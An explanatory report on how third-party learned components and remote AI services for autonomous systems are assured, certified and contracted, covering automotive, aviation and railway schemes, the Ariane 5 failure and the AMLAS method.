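# Certifying and contracting third-party learning modules and services for autonomous systems

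## The components, the parties and the decision to adopt

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that make their own decisions and act on them without human supervision, such as driverless cars, drones, warehouse robots and software agents. *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) uses the term in this sense. Firms rarely build every part of such a system. They buy, license or download models, control software and sensor software from other organisations, and they rent remote AI services. Each separately supplied part is a component. Its supplier makes or provides it, and its adopter puts it into a system and decides that the system may run with it.

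The adopter always has to be satisfied with the component before the system runs, because the decision to adopt is its own. In some industries an outside certifier or a government regulator has to be satisfied too, and the company that will run the system from day to day may have its own demands. They need to know whether the component will do its job in this particular system, in the places and weather where the system will work, and whether the system will stay acceptably safe when the component fails. How much of that anyone can check beforehand depends a good deal on what the supplier lets them see.

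### What the adopter can inspect

A trained model is a mathematical formula whose numerical settings, the weights, come from running a learning algorithm on data. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) describes one with 34 billion parameters, for developing self-driving vehicles. The model can use camera images and a record of the vehicle's recent motion to produce a path for the next 6.4 seconds, as 64 points a tenth of a second apart. Anyone can download the weights and the source code, so an adopter can run the model on its own recordings as often as it likes, but nobody can tell from the weights alone what the model will do at a given junction. The training data include roughly 115,000 hours of driving video, which NVIDIA describes only in summary. The company had tested the model on a single type of processor, and it tells integrators to test both the component alone and the whole system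 again with data from their own use.

Hand-written algorithms are the easiest components to inspect, provided the supplier shares the source code. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes DAISY, a prototype that helps hospital emergency departments decide what care each patient needs. Its rules engine applies clinician-specified rules to a patient's vital signs, symptoms and other details, then suggests diagnoses and tests to a clinician, who makes the final decision. The developers deliberately made the reasoning open to examination so that clinicians could compare it with their own.

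A connector joins a system to an outside tool, data source, device or service. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026), a review of 58 documents on auditing how AI systems fit together, gives the example of an interface that carries patients' electronic records to a diagnostic model and may introduce formatting errors on the way. The diagnosis could then be wrong even if the records and the model are both sound. An adopter with the connector's source code can read it, and can log every message that passes through, but will learn little from either step about the outside tool, data source, device or service itself.

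Sensor software turns raw signals into a description of the surroundings. The cases collected by Farrell and colleagues include an underwater vehicle that follows a pipe or cable, using neural networks to label the regions of a sonar image. The researchers in that case had access to the networks and could verify them directly. A buyer may see anything from a compiled program to the full set of labelled images, depending on what the supplier agrees to share. For cars, the interview study *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023) found that a safety argument for such software needs records that trace design decisions back to the data and the labels, so a carmaker needs far more than the program.

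An adopter of a remote service sees only its inputs and outputs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) describes a model that developers access over the internet. A robot sends it text, images, video or audio and gets text back. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the model can follow a continuous video feed to judge a robot's progress, call user-defined functions, and coordinate several robots. But Google DeepMind tells users to keep it out of safety-critical work, naming healthcare and transportation, which rules out a large share of the systems whose builders might want it.

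A supplier can also withdraw a remote service. TechDevNotes recorded in *Gemini API docs updates* (2026), an outside log of changes to Google's documentation, that the previous robotics model would shut down on August 31, 2026, a month after the new one appeared. Davis and colleagues report that Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, had its access to Anthropic's Claude revoked without notice, which disrupted more than 60 accounts and left the firm with an online form as its only recourse.

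### The parties and what they know

Six parties take part in supplying, checking and running a component, and each holds information that the others usually lack.

| Party | Role | What it usually knows and the others do not |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Makes or provides the component | The training data, the failures during development, the changes between versions |
| Adopter | Puts the component into a system and decides that it may run | The other parts, how they interact, and what the system does when one of them stops |
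| Broker | Lists, matches or distributes components, and sometimes vets them | Which suppliers offer what, and how widely each version has spread |
| Certifier | Examines a component or system against stated requirements and issues a certificate | How one applicant's confidential evidence compares with another's |
| Regulator | Sets the legal duties and enforces them | Accident and incident reports from across an industry |
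| Operator | Runs the finished system | Who really uses it, where and when, and how often people have to step in |

A single company can hold several of these roles. *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg* (Popa, 2026) reports that Volkswagen's subsidiary Moia began carrying passengers in self-driving Volkswagen vans in Hamburg in July 2026, so one corporate group both supplies the vehicle and operates the service. In the United States, the roles for the same van are due to be divided among more companies. *The VW ID. Buzz Is Getting A New Job As A Robotaxi* (Stumpf) describes a plan by May Mobility, a developer of driving systems, to fit its technology to 10,000 of the vans over five years. Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft could be the first to receive them, from 2028. Volkswagen would then be a supplier, May Mobility the adopter, and the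 ride-hailing company, if it ran the fleet, the operator.

As more parties become involved in a system, each one sees less of it. Davis and colleagues cite an audit of AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca, where outside partners had supplied training data and models. Dependence on those vendors limited what both the company and the auditors could examine. The supplier also lacks information, because it doesn't know the adopter's system. In *Automotive Perception Software Development*, one interviewee said that perception software does not suit the classical arrangement in which "you just write what you want and then you get it". Carmakers were willing to pay extra for joint teams because development needed regular feedback from both sides.

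### Testing, verification, certification and the assurance case

Testing means running a component or system on chosen inputs and comparing its outputs with the correct ones. Verification is the broader task of showing that a component or system meets its specification, whether by testing, inspection or mathematical proof. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) distinguishes verification from validation, which means checking whether a component or system suits its intended purpose. A component can pass verification but fail validation if its specification left out something the purpose required.

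Fisher and colleagues define certification as an independent body's determination that a system complies with regulations, which they call a legal rather than a scientific assessment. In *Just-in-Time Certification*, Rushby (2007) divides this judgement into claims, evidence and argument. The claims specify which harms to consider and how much risk to tolerate. The evidence comes from tests, analyses and reviews, and the argument connects it to the claims.

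Some of the claims are very demanding. For a commercial aircraft, the usual limit on the probability of a catastrophic failure is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Rushby derives this figure from a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, which accumulates about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failures, there are 100 kinds of failure. For the fleet to avoid all of them over its life, each can have a probability of only about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Rushby estimates that direct measurement can establish software failure rates only down to about 10⁻³ per hour, so the claim needs evidence beyond test results.

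An assurance case, also called a safety case, sets out in writing what the developer claims about safety for a stated use, the evidence, and why the claims follow from the evidence. Under the older, standards-based approach, an applicant follows a prescribed process and produces prescribed evidence, but the reasoning that connects these to safety stays largely implicit. That approach works well for products much like earlier ones but poorly for new kinds of product. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls the safety case the most widely used approach to developing safety-critical autonomous systems.

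### Why a certificate for a part is not a certificate for the whole

Aviation has the longest experience here, and it certifies large units. Under the US rule reproduced in ARSA's *Regulatory Compliance Training* (2024), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues type certificates for aircraft, engines and propellers. Under the online federal regulations (eCFR), an airworthiness approval can also cover a single part or component, certifying that it conforms to its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. Finding that a part conforms to its design does not establish that every aeroplane that might carry it is safe.

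Rushby (2001), in *Modular Certification*, illustrates the difference with Concorde's tyres. In normal use, an engineer considers their strength, their grip in the wet, the weight they bear and the heat they give off after take-off. These all involve a known boundary between tyre and aircraft. But a disintegrating tyre can also penetrate the fuel tanks in the wing, and no description of the normal boundary includes that. The danger might not exist on another aeroplane, so the only way to find out is to examine the tyre on the aeroplane in question, which means certifying the aeroplane.

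The same holds for software. Rushby considers an engine controller and the controller for the thrust reversers, which help an aircraft slow down after landing. The reverser's software may use sensor data from the engine controller, so certifying that software requires assumptions about the engine controller, including how it behaves after it has failed. Certification has to show not only that things work, as verification does, but also that they cannot go badly wrong while other things are going wrong. A supplier can state some of its assumptions as assumptions of use, which are conditions the adopter must satisfy for the supplier's safety claims to hold, but somebody still has to check them against the real system.

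Integration failures can be deadly even in an industry that audits for them. Davis and colleagues list two such failures among the main contributors to the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people: Boeing updated and deployed control software without adequate review, and pilots lacked training in countering the resulting errors. AI has much less of this kind of auditing. They cite a count in which more than 57 per cent of responsible-AI measures target the model and 3 per cent target the full system. There is also no agreed way to get from assuring a model to assuring a full system. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls combining evidence about components into defensible claims about a system the central scientific problem, and warns against reducing proofs, statistics, simulations and field observations to a single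 confidence score.

### Why learned components are harder

Everything so far also applies to ordinary software, but each step is harder with a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than hand-written rules.

Nobody can completely specify what a learned perception module should do. An engineer can state what a brake controller must output for each input in its range, but there is no such statement of what counts as a car in a grid of pixels. The training examples serve as the specification instead, and since no one can collect an example of every possible input, the National Academies conclude that this specification will always be incomplete. The gaps can hide unintended behavior. Researchers found, for example, that one system for telling bears from dogs relied heavily on snow in the background. The commercial difficulty begins when a company orders a module.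 *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) reports, from interviews with 19 experts at five companies, that practitioners struggled to break specifications down for the learned parts. If verification means checking a module against its specification, the supplier and adopter may have no adequate written specification to check it against.

Performance also depends heavily on the places, speeds, weather, users and tasks for which the system is meant to work. Engineers call a formal description of these operating conditions the operational design domain. Moia's pilot in Hamburg has a narrow one, with up to five vans at launch in an area of about four square miles, designated stops, and a safety monitor in every vehicle, as Popa reports. A learned component can fail abruptly in conditions that its training data did not cover. The National Academies describe a robot whose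 success at grasping objects dropped drastically when the scene or the shape of its gripper changed, and they note that medical imaging systems trained at a university hospital often do worse at a hospital with a different mix of patients. A supplier's test score therefore applies only to the supplier's conditions. The adopter can try to prevent the system from running outside its intended conditions, but the detector for fog or failing light may itself be a learned component that makes mistakes. Operating conditions also change over time. New kinds of vehicle, for example, appear on the road whether or not anyone has updated the system.

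That drift forces retraining, which changes the component. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), concentrates on static models, whose weights stay fixed after training. When developers retrain on data from service, a new static model replaces the old one. The new model may handle the new vehicles but fail on something the old one got right, so evidence about the old model does not automatically apply to the new one. The National Academies nonetheless treat continual data collection and retraining as a requirement for systems that will meet novel objects, so adopters of these systems need changes that put their evidence out of date.

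An adopter that holds the weights decides when to switch models, but with a remote service the supplier may make that decision. In October 2026 Google retired a general-purpose model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and began automatically routing requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google, 2026). A software agent whose code still named the old model kept running on a new one that its developers might never have tested.

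## Certifying a component before its final system is known

A supplier with fifty customers would rather do its safety work once than fifty times. But safety depends on the whole system, and the supplier may start work before it has any adopters. The car, aircraft and railway industries solve this in similar ways. The supplier describes the system it expects, does its safety work for that system, and hands over the description with the component. The adopter then compares the description with the system it is building. The industries differ on who has to sign off, and on whether anyone will do so before a first real system exists.

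### Cars: the safety element out of context

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software. Engineers applying it normally start from the vehicle. They define a function, list the hazards if it fails, and rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often people are exposed to it and whether they could still avoid the harm. The rating, called an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), runs up to D, the most demanding. ISO (2018), the guidance part of the standard, uses an airbag as an example. One hazard is that the airbag inflates when it shouldn't, so the safety goal is for it to inflate only in a crash that calls for it. Engineers might meet that goal with two accelerometers mounted at different angles and two independent firing circuits, both of which must close before the airbag inflates.

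The maker of the accelerometer has no vehicle to start from, so it can develop its product as a safety element out of context, a safety-related part developed without a particular vehicle in mind. The part can be a chip, a piece of software or a larger system, but not a complete vehicle function. *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, by Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, describes one such part, a software component that moves the lifting arm of a construction machine to a preset position. Its developers built it once for use in two different machines.

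The supplier begins by assuming what it would otherwise learn from the vehicle's designers: what the part is for, which hazards its failure could cause and at what ASIL, what it connects to, and how quickly it must respond. It then derives safety requirements from these assumptions. For example, if it assumes that a late output could be dangerous, it needs a requirement for handling late outputs.

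According to *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), a guide from the certification company Intertek, the supplier then gathers evidence by verifying the requirements, testing whether the part's self-diagnosis catches faults, and checking how well the part withstands its environment. The supplier can't test the vehicle because it doesn't exist yet, so it must declare which steps of the standard it left out, justify each omission, and explain how safety is maintained without that step.

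The supplier then writes a safety manual, which explains how to integrate, configure and test the component and lists the assumptions of use. In one such manual, the chipmaker Microchip requires anyone integrating its chip for a safety function to fulfil every listed assumption and comply with the selected diagnostic mechanisms.

Finally, the adopter checks each assumption. If the supplier assumed ASIL B but the carmaker's hazard analysis gives ASIL D, or if the supplier relied on a separate monitor that the carmaker never planned to fit, the supplier's safety argument no longer holds, as Intertek warns. The carmaker then has to change the vehicle to make the assumption true, get the part changed, or reopen the safety case and produce new evidence for the intended use.

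No public authority approves the part under ISO 26262. The supplier is responsible for its manual, which it sometimes supports with a commercial certifier's report, and the carmaker is responsible for the vehicle. The two companies can divide the tasks in a development interface agreement, covered later with the commercial contracts. Another carmaker using the part can reuse the supplier's requirements, analyses and test results, but has to do the vehicle-level testing itself.

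The scheme is weakest when the component is handed over to its adopter. Šljivo and colleagues found that the standard's first edition listed the information an adopter needs but gave no guidance on how to capture the assumptions systematically or check them. They proposed writing the assumptions as component contracts, which are covered in a separate section below. The guidance on these elements is also only informative, so compliance doesn't require following it. The 2018 edition is still current, and a draft of its successor went out for a twelve-week ballot on October 14, 2026, according to ISO (2026).

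### Aviation: a real aircraft comes first

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can accept an aircraft software component for reuse before the later systems that will use it are known. *Reusable Software Components* (2004), FAA advisory circular AC 20-148, covers software such as operating systems, libraries and communication protocols. The FAA accepts a component for the first time only as part of a real certification project, and it writes the supplier an acceptance letter only after approving a product or piece of equipment that contains the component. The first customer usually pays more than it would for ordinary software, because it helps to qualify the component for later customers.

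Under the circular, the supplier states, for each objective of DO-178B, the industry's guidance on developing airborne software, whether it seeks full, partial or no credit, what it assumes about the adopter, what evidence it has, and what remains for the adopter to do. If the adopter has any work left to do on an objective, the credit is at most partial, even when the supplier has specified that work exactly.

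The adopter usually still has plenty of certification work to do. The supplier typically cannot finish the analyses of timing and memory use, because they depend on the computer in the aircraft. It also cannot settle how its software exchanges data and control with the other programs on board, or do the flight tests. A supplier may assume that the adopter will use the same source code, compiler and compiler settings. An adopter that changes any of these loses the certification credit that depended on it.

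The company applying for approval submits the component's records along with its own. After approval, the FAA sends the supplier an acceptance letter that records the exact version, its assumptions and limitations, and any known problems. The FAA must also stress in the letter that accepting the component in one project does not approve it for another. A later applicant can use the component without a fresh FAA review of the supplier's data if the component is unchanged, the new use stays within the letter's limits, and no new concerns arise. The applicant must still confirm every assumption, finish the incomplete objectives, and review how the component has performed in service.

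Some of the circular's less prominent provisions would suit other industries too. A supplier can place its source code in escrow instead of giving it to a customer, but must still make it available to the FAA. It must keep a list of everyone who buys or uses the component and send them reports of problems found in service. It must also maintain the data that engineers would need to support the component if the supplier went out of business.

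The acceptance letter does not cover modified versions of the component. After any change, the companies involved must analyse what it affects and get the component accepted again in a project. A mandatory safety order against one aircraft system can also end the component's reusable status everywhere else.

One of the first components to go through this process was a module that digitises and compresses voice. Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) reports that Rockwell Collins put it in a radio certified on a Delta Air Lines Boeing 737-800 in October 2004. Letters seem to have stayed rare. Jeppesen (2009) described the one it received for software that displays electronic charts as only the second the FAA had issued. That count may be too low, since Aviation Week's *LynuxWorks has received an FAA* reports another letter for an operating system. The FAA still lists the 2004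 circular as active, although it refers throughout to DO-178B, which DO-178C has since replaced.

### Aviation: accepting a shared computer in stages

Aircraft makers used to give each function its own computer. Under integrated modular avionics, several functions from different suppliers run on one shared platform. A fault in the platform can disable several functions at once, and programs that worked separately can interfere with each other. DO-297, a 2005 document from the standards body RTCA, divides approval of such a system into stages, which the FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)* describes as tasks.

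1. The platform supplier develops the shared computing resources and the mechanisms that keep programs apart, and documents the limits within which the platform can be used.
2. Each application supplier establishes how much of those resources its program needs, and verifies that the program stays within the platform's limits.
3. The system integrator verifies the whole set of applications together on the configured platform.
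4. The aircraft maker integrates the system into the aircraft.

The third stage is necessary because two programs can each stay within the platform's limits and still compete for the same memory or data connection. Keeping programs apart also makes reuse practical, because if the platform reliably confines each program's faults, an adopter has much less reason to re-examine the flight display after replacing the maintenance software.

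The FAA's *AC 20-170* provides for issuing and cancelling acceptance letters for individual components. The FAA approves the complete installation separately, with the aircraft. A later project can reuse the evidence for an accepted platform or application, but the integrator has to redo the third stage for each new combination. In Europe, EASA's *AMC 20-170* (2018) also gives credit for staged acceptance, using a European equivalent of DO-297. The FAA amended its circular in 2013 and has released a draft replacement, AC 20-170A, for public comment.

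### Railways: three levels of safety case

A railway signalling supplier sells the same equipment to many railways, and each railway installs it in many places. CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2003), the European standard for electronic signalling, has separate safety cases for equipment for any application, equipment for a class of applications, and systems for one specific application.

For a computer that prevents two trains from being sent along conflicting routes, the generic product case covers the computer itself, whatever railway uses it. The generic application case covers the computer set up to follow, for example, one national railway's signalling rules. The specific application case covers the installation at one station, with its actual tracks, points and signals. A case that relies on a more general one inherits its safety-related application conditions, which serve the same purpose as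 assumptions of use. The engineers at the station must show that they meet each condition, or pass it on to the people who will run the equipment.

The middle level, which has no equivalent in the two aviation schemes or the car standard, saves a great deal of work. By the tenth station, the railway already has a safety case for its operating rules, so the engineers can concentrate on the site.

The supplier usually prepares the generic cases, and whoever delivers the installation prepares the specific one. CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2026) provides for an independent safety assessment and for acceptance of the system, but leaves the approval process to the safety authorities, so final approval depends on the country. It replaces the 2018 edition, and BSI's *BS EN 50129* (2026) is the current British version. The new edition does not necessarily apply to systems that railways had already accepted.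 If a railway modifies part of an old system, the new part may comply with the new edition and the rest with the old one, but nobody can then declare the whole system compliant with a single edition.

### Ariane 5

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of an independent inquiry board, traces the failure to a component reused from Ariane 4 with its software almost unchanged.

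The component was the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement and sends the measurements to the main computer that steers the engines. Part of its software aligned the sensors before launch. On Ariane 4, this part kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the launch team could restart a countdown interrupted in its last seconds without repeating an alignment of 45 minutes or more. The team had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have common software.

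The alignment software calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold at most 32,767. The value always fitted on Ariane 4's path. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the value became too large. The conversion failed and the unit shut itself down, as its specification required for any such error. The backup unit, which ran identical software, had shut down at most 72 milliseconds earlier. The main computer treated the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the nozzles to their extreme position, and the rocket broke apart under the aerodynamic load.

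The developers had identified seven variables that could overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the processor's load under 80 per cent, reasoning that physical limits or a large margin would prevent an overflow. This reasoning was correct for Ariane 4, but the source code did not refer to it directly, and the volume of documentation hid it from outside reviewers. The project's partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the component's specification, so the supplier was not required to test against it.

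The supplier tested the unit under environmental conditions harsher than the engineers expected on Ariane 5, but nobody tested it with the new rocket's flight path. Full-system simulations could also have exposed the problem. The programme had planned to include the real units in them, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead, partly because it considered the units already fully qualified. The board accepted the technical arguments for this decision, but judged it risky to treat such critical equipment as validated by its own tests or by its use on Ariane 4. When investigators ran the software with the actual trajectory, it failed just as it had in flight.

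A safety manual might have prevented the Ariane 5 accident, but only if it had stated the largest horizontal velocity the software could handle in the first 40 seconds of flight. The Ariane 5 team could then have compared that limit with their trajectory. The Lions report recommended almost exactly this: that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software, state all restrictions on the use of equipment, and include trajectory data in specifications and test requirements. The accident is also a reason not to rely on a component's record, because the successful Ariane 4 flights were evidence only about the Ariane 4 trajectory.

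### Assumptions that are hard to state for a learned component

The missing assumption on Ariane 5 would have fitted in one line, because it concerned the size of one number. A camera-based pedestrian detector takes millions of numbers as input, and no limit on any one of them separates the scenes it can handle from those it can't. The supplier can write "daylight, dry roads, below 50 km/h", and the adopter can check that. But the scenes must also resemble the training data in whatever respects the model turned out to depend on, which is much harder to write down. Guidance on autonomous systems from the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, gives system builders a different objective: "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated." That is sensible, but it means the adopter has to build a protective mechanism instead of checking an assumption beforehand.

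An error rate also depends on how often each situation occurs in the test. Suppose a detector misses 1 per cent of pedestrians at night and 0.1 per cent by day. If a tenth of the pedestrians in the supplier's test appear at night, the overall rate is 0.19 per cent. An adopter that encounters 60 per cent of its pedestrians at night would have a rate of 0.64 per cent, more than three times as high, even if it stays within the stated operating conditions. A safety manual for such a component therefore needs separate results for each condition, and the supplier has to know which conditions to separate.

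Even the assumption about the computer, which is routine for ordinary software, becomes difficult for a machine-learning component. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) describes an experiment that ran 87,840 variants of machine-learning models on five makes of processor. Outputs agreed with those from an NVIDIA chip in 99.8 per cent of cases on an AMD chip but only 85.9 per cent on an Apple chip, and the processors gave no warning of the differences. In another experiment, one language model's accuracy on a mathematics test varied by about 9 per cent when researchers changed only the type of processor, the number of processors and the number of inputs processed at once. Requiring the same processor may therefore not be enough. European aviation guidance already reflects part of this problem. An adopter that changes the hardware or software running a trained model must analyse which safety objectives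 to reassess, and the earlier certification does not automatically carry over (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*).

The most difficult assumptions to deal with are those that nobody decided to make. Ariane's developers chose to leave three variables unprotected, and a determined reviewer could have found the unprotected conversion in the code. When a model learns during training to rely on snow to recognise bears, a reviewer cannot find that reliance in any line of code. The supplier can test for the dependencies it suspects, but it cannot list the others in a manual.

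The problem is easier when a network replaces a calculation that engineers already understand. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a Collins Aerospace function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It uses a compact neural network instead of a slower conventional algorithm. The pilot always makes the decision, and the FAA agreed on a way to show that the function complies with FAA rules. Engineers can compare such a network's answers with the algorithm's for any flight they choose, which they cannot do for a pedestrian detector.

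## Evidence for a learned component and what testing cannot rule out

A supplier that can't write down everything its detector depends on can still show how it built and tested the detector. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for turning such evidence into an assurance case. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through AMLAS's six stages for an imaginary car whose camera software must recognise stop signs. The paper doesn't divide the work between companies, but for a bought-in detector the division follows fairly directly from who has the data, the training records and the vehicle.

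### The six stages of AMLAS

The first stage, scoping, settles what the system needs from the detector, and the adopter must supply nearly all of this information. Someone must decide how many stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They then need to know how many signs the car will pass, how many video frames the decision software needs before it acts, and how far the car travels while braking. For the imaginary car, this analysis produces three requirements. The detector must find a stop sign in 95 per cent of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres on the planned path. False detections must occur in less than 1 per cent of frames, and the detector must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

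These numbers make sense only in the context of the whole car. At 30 frames a second, a detector that barely met the 1 per cent limit would produce a false stop sign detection about every three seconds. The car would be usable only if its decision software waited for a sign to appear in several frames, and the detector's supplier may never see that software. Without the adopter's help, the supplier can only guess the figures and list them in its safety manual.

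The second stage translates the requirements into measures that machine-learning engineers use. Paterson and colleagues choose a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its reports are correct and how closely it locates each sign in the image. The detector must maintain that score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign. The supplier can calculate the score, but it also has to show that a detector scoring 0.90 meets the three original requirements, which requires facts about the car. For example, the score measures position by how far two boxes overlap in the image, while the requirement is in metres, and converting one to the other depends on the camera's lens and position. Two detectors with the same score can also miss different numbers of signs. Paterson and colleagues warn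 that a single threshold rarely captures safe performance, so an adopter should ask for the separate error rates.

The third stage concerns data, which should be relevant to the place of use, accurately labelled, balanced between classes, and complete across the conditions. Most of this evidence exists only at the supplier. In the example, the images come from Germany and the car will drive in Britain, so the team has to remove signs that British roads don't have. It trains its labellers to handle partly hidden objects and checks a random sample of their work. It also finds too few images of heavy rain and adds synthetic ones. An adopter could not discover any of this from the weights. Only the adopter, however, can provide recordings from its own camera on its own routes to compare with the training images. Completeness is the hardest criterion to meet. The six conditions in the example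 have three or four levels each, which makes 1,728 combinations, and the team needs images of every combination that can occur.

The evidence for the fourth stage, training, is mainly a log of what the developers tried and why, which the supplier again holds. In the example, the developers start from a model already trained for a self-driving truck. This saves time but adds another party to the supply chain, and an adopter would need signed provenance records to confirm the model's origin. The developers finish with many candidate models that meet the requirements, some missing fewer signs and others raising fewer false alarms. The adopter should have a say in choosing among them, because which model is better depends on what the car does after each kind of error.

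Verification, the fifth stage, uses data that the developers have not seen. Testers look for difficult but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. They also add artificial fog until the detector no longer meets its requirement, which in an illustrative graph happens at 0.5 on a scale of fog intensity. Someone must then work out what 0.5 corresponds to on the adopter's roads. For some networks, engineers can prove that no fog below a certain level will cause the network to misclassify any image in the test set. Such proofs take too much computation for many industrial networks, and they don't cover images outside the set. An adopter of a remote service can repeat the tests, but repeating the proofs requires the network's weights. No adopter can use the traditional measure of how thoroughly software has been tested, which is the share of the code that the tests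 exercise. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so a single test gives 100 per cent coverage.

Only the adopter can complete the sixth stage, deployment, because it has the vehicle. The computer in the imaginary car needs a lighter software library than the one the developers used. The lighter library stores the weights at lower precision, which may make the detector less accurate, so the team runs the verification tests again on the car's hardware. The supplier states its assumptions about hardware, libraries and sensors, and the adopter checks them and monitors the detector in service. Engineers may have to revisit the hazard analysis because of what they find in monitoring. After a team had applied AMLAS to a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer, clinical use revealed that the system could correctly report cancer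 but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard nobody had listed.

AMLAS gives engineers an outline for the whole argument, but it doesn't settle how much evidence is enough. The open questions Paterson and colleagues list include how to define precise safety metrics and how to justify the criteria for data. Other teams have used the method for a wildfire alert system, an emergency braking function and a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. Those studies are evidence that engineers can follow the method, but they don't measure whether it prevents accidents. AMLAS was also designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before deployment, so it leaves out much of what software agents now use.

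### Road and aviation standards

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, a standard for functions that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation, such as a camera facing a low sun. Its subjects largely match the stages of AMLAS, from safety requirements through data and verification to measures during operation, and Paterson and colleagues count it among the industry guidance that AMLAS has supported. ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard. A carmaker and a supplier can use ISO/PAS 8800 to agree on the evidence the supplier will hand over. As with ISO 26262, no public authority approves the component.

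The equivalent for aviation is still a draft. A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, is writing it, and EUROCAE calls it ED-324 while SAE calls it ARP6983. The committee released a draft for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication date, but the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists a target of December 31, 2026, with supporting information and use cases to follow by mid-2027.

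The first edition will cover only assurance levels C and D, which aviation assigns to functions whose failure would have less serious effects. The committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B, where a failure could be catastrophic or nearly so. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has said that it will not accept learned components at those two levels at first. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, neither EASA nor the FAA lowers the level just because the learned component is a small part of a larger system. ED-324 treats a model, together with the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs, as one unit. Engineers must integrate the model before they can check whether the installed version still behaves like the trained one, so a supplier can't finish that check alone.

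EASA published its first proposal on trustworthy AI on November 10, 2025 (EASA, 2026). Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had yet to publish its responses in September. EASA wants these general rules in place before a second proposal applies them to individual branches of aviation. Until then, applicants work from EASA's concept papers. The second issue, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people or works alongside them. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue, which adds reinforcement learning and operations with no human user present, and took comments until August 12 (EASA, 2026). These papers set objectives, but *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines cover the tools and methods for meeting them.

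The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects, and it objects that too much of the ED-324 draft concerns the development process and too little concerns the trained model installed on the aircraft. This matters to anyone buying a component because the supplier holds the evidence about the process, whereas an adopter with access to the finished model could produce much of the evidence about the model itself, including its error rate, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and its behaviour outside its operating conditions. If the FAA's view prevails, adopters will depend less on suppliers' records, although the FAA also wants to know whether the data covered the full range of valid inputs.

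EASA's second concept paper covers the reuse of approved models. It sets out which objectives an applicant must address again after each of four kinds of change.

| What changes | Data | Training and the trained model | Implementation on the target computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The installation | Address again, for the new operating conditions | Address most objectives again | Address nearly all objectives again |
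| The application | Address again | Address again | Address again |
| The development environment | Reuse nearly all earlier evidence | Address again | Address again |
| The computer that runs the model | Reuse nearly all earlier evidence | Reuse earlier evidence | Address again |

A new installation reopens the questions about data and most of those about the model, even though the model and its purpose stay the same.

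### A changed camera feeding an unchanged model

Cameras show why installation matters. Camera software needs calibration figures for the lens and for the camera's height and direction on the vehicle. The supplier can provide a calibration procedure and state the largest error its software tolerates, but the adopter has to calibrate each vehicle and recalibrate it after a repair shop replaces the windscreen in front of the camera.

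Small errors in camera alignment cause position errors that grow with distance. If a camera points 0.9 degrees to one side of where the software assumes, the software will misplace a sign 80 metres away by about 1.26 metres. That exceeds the 1.2 metres allowed in the AMLAS example, even if the detector found the sign perfectly in the image.

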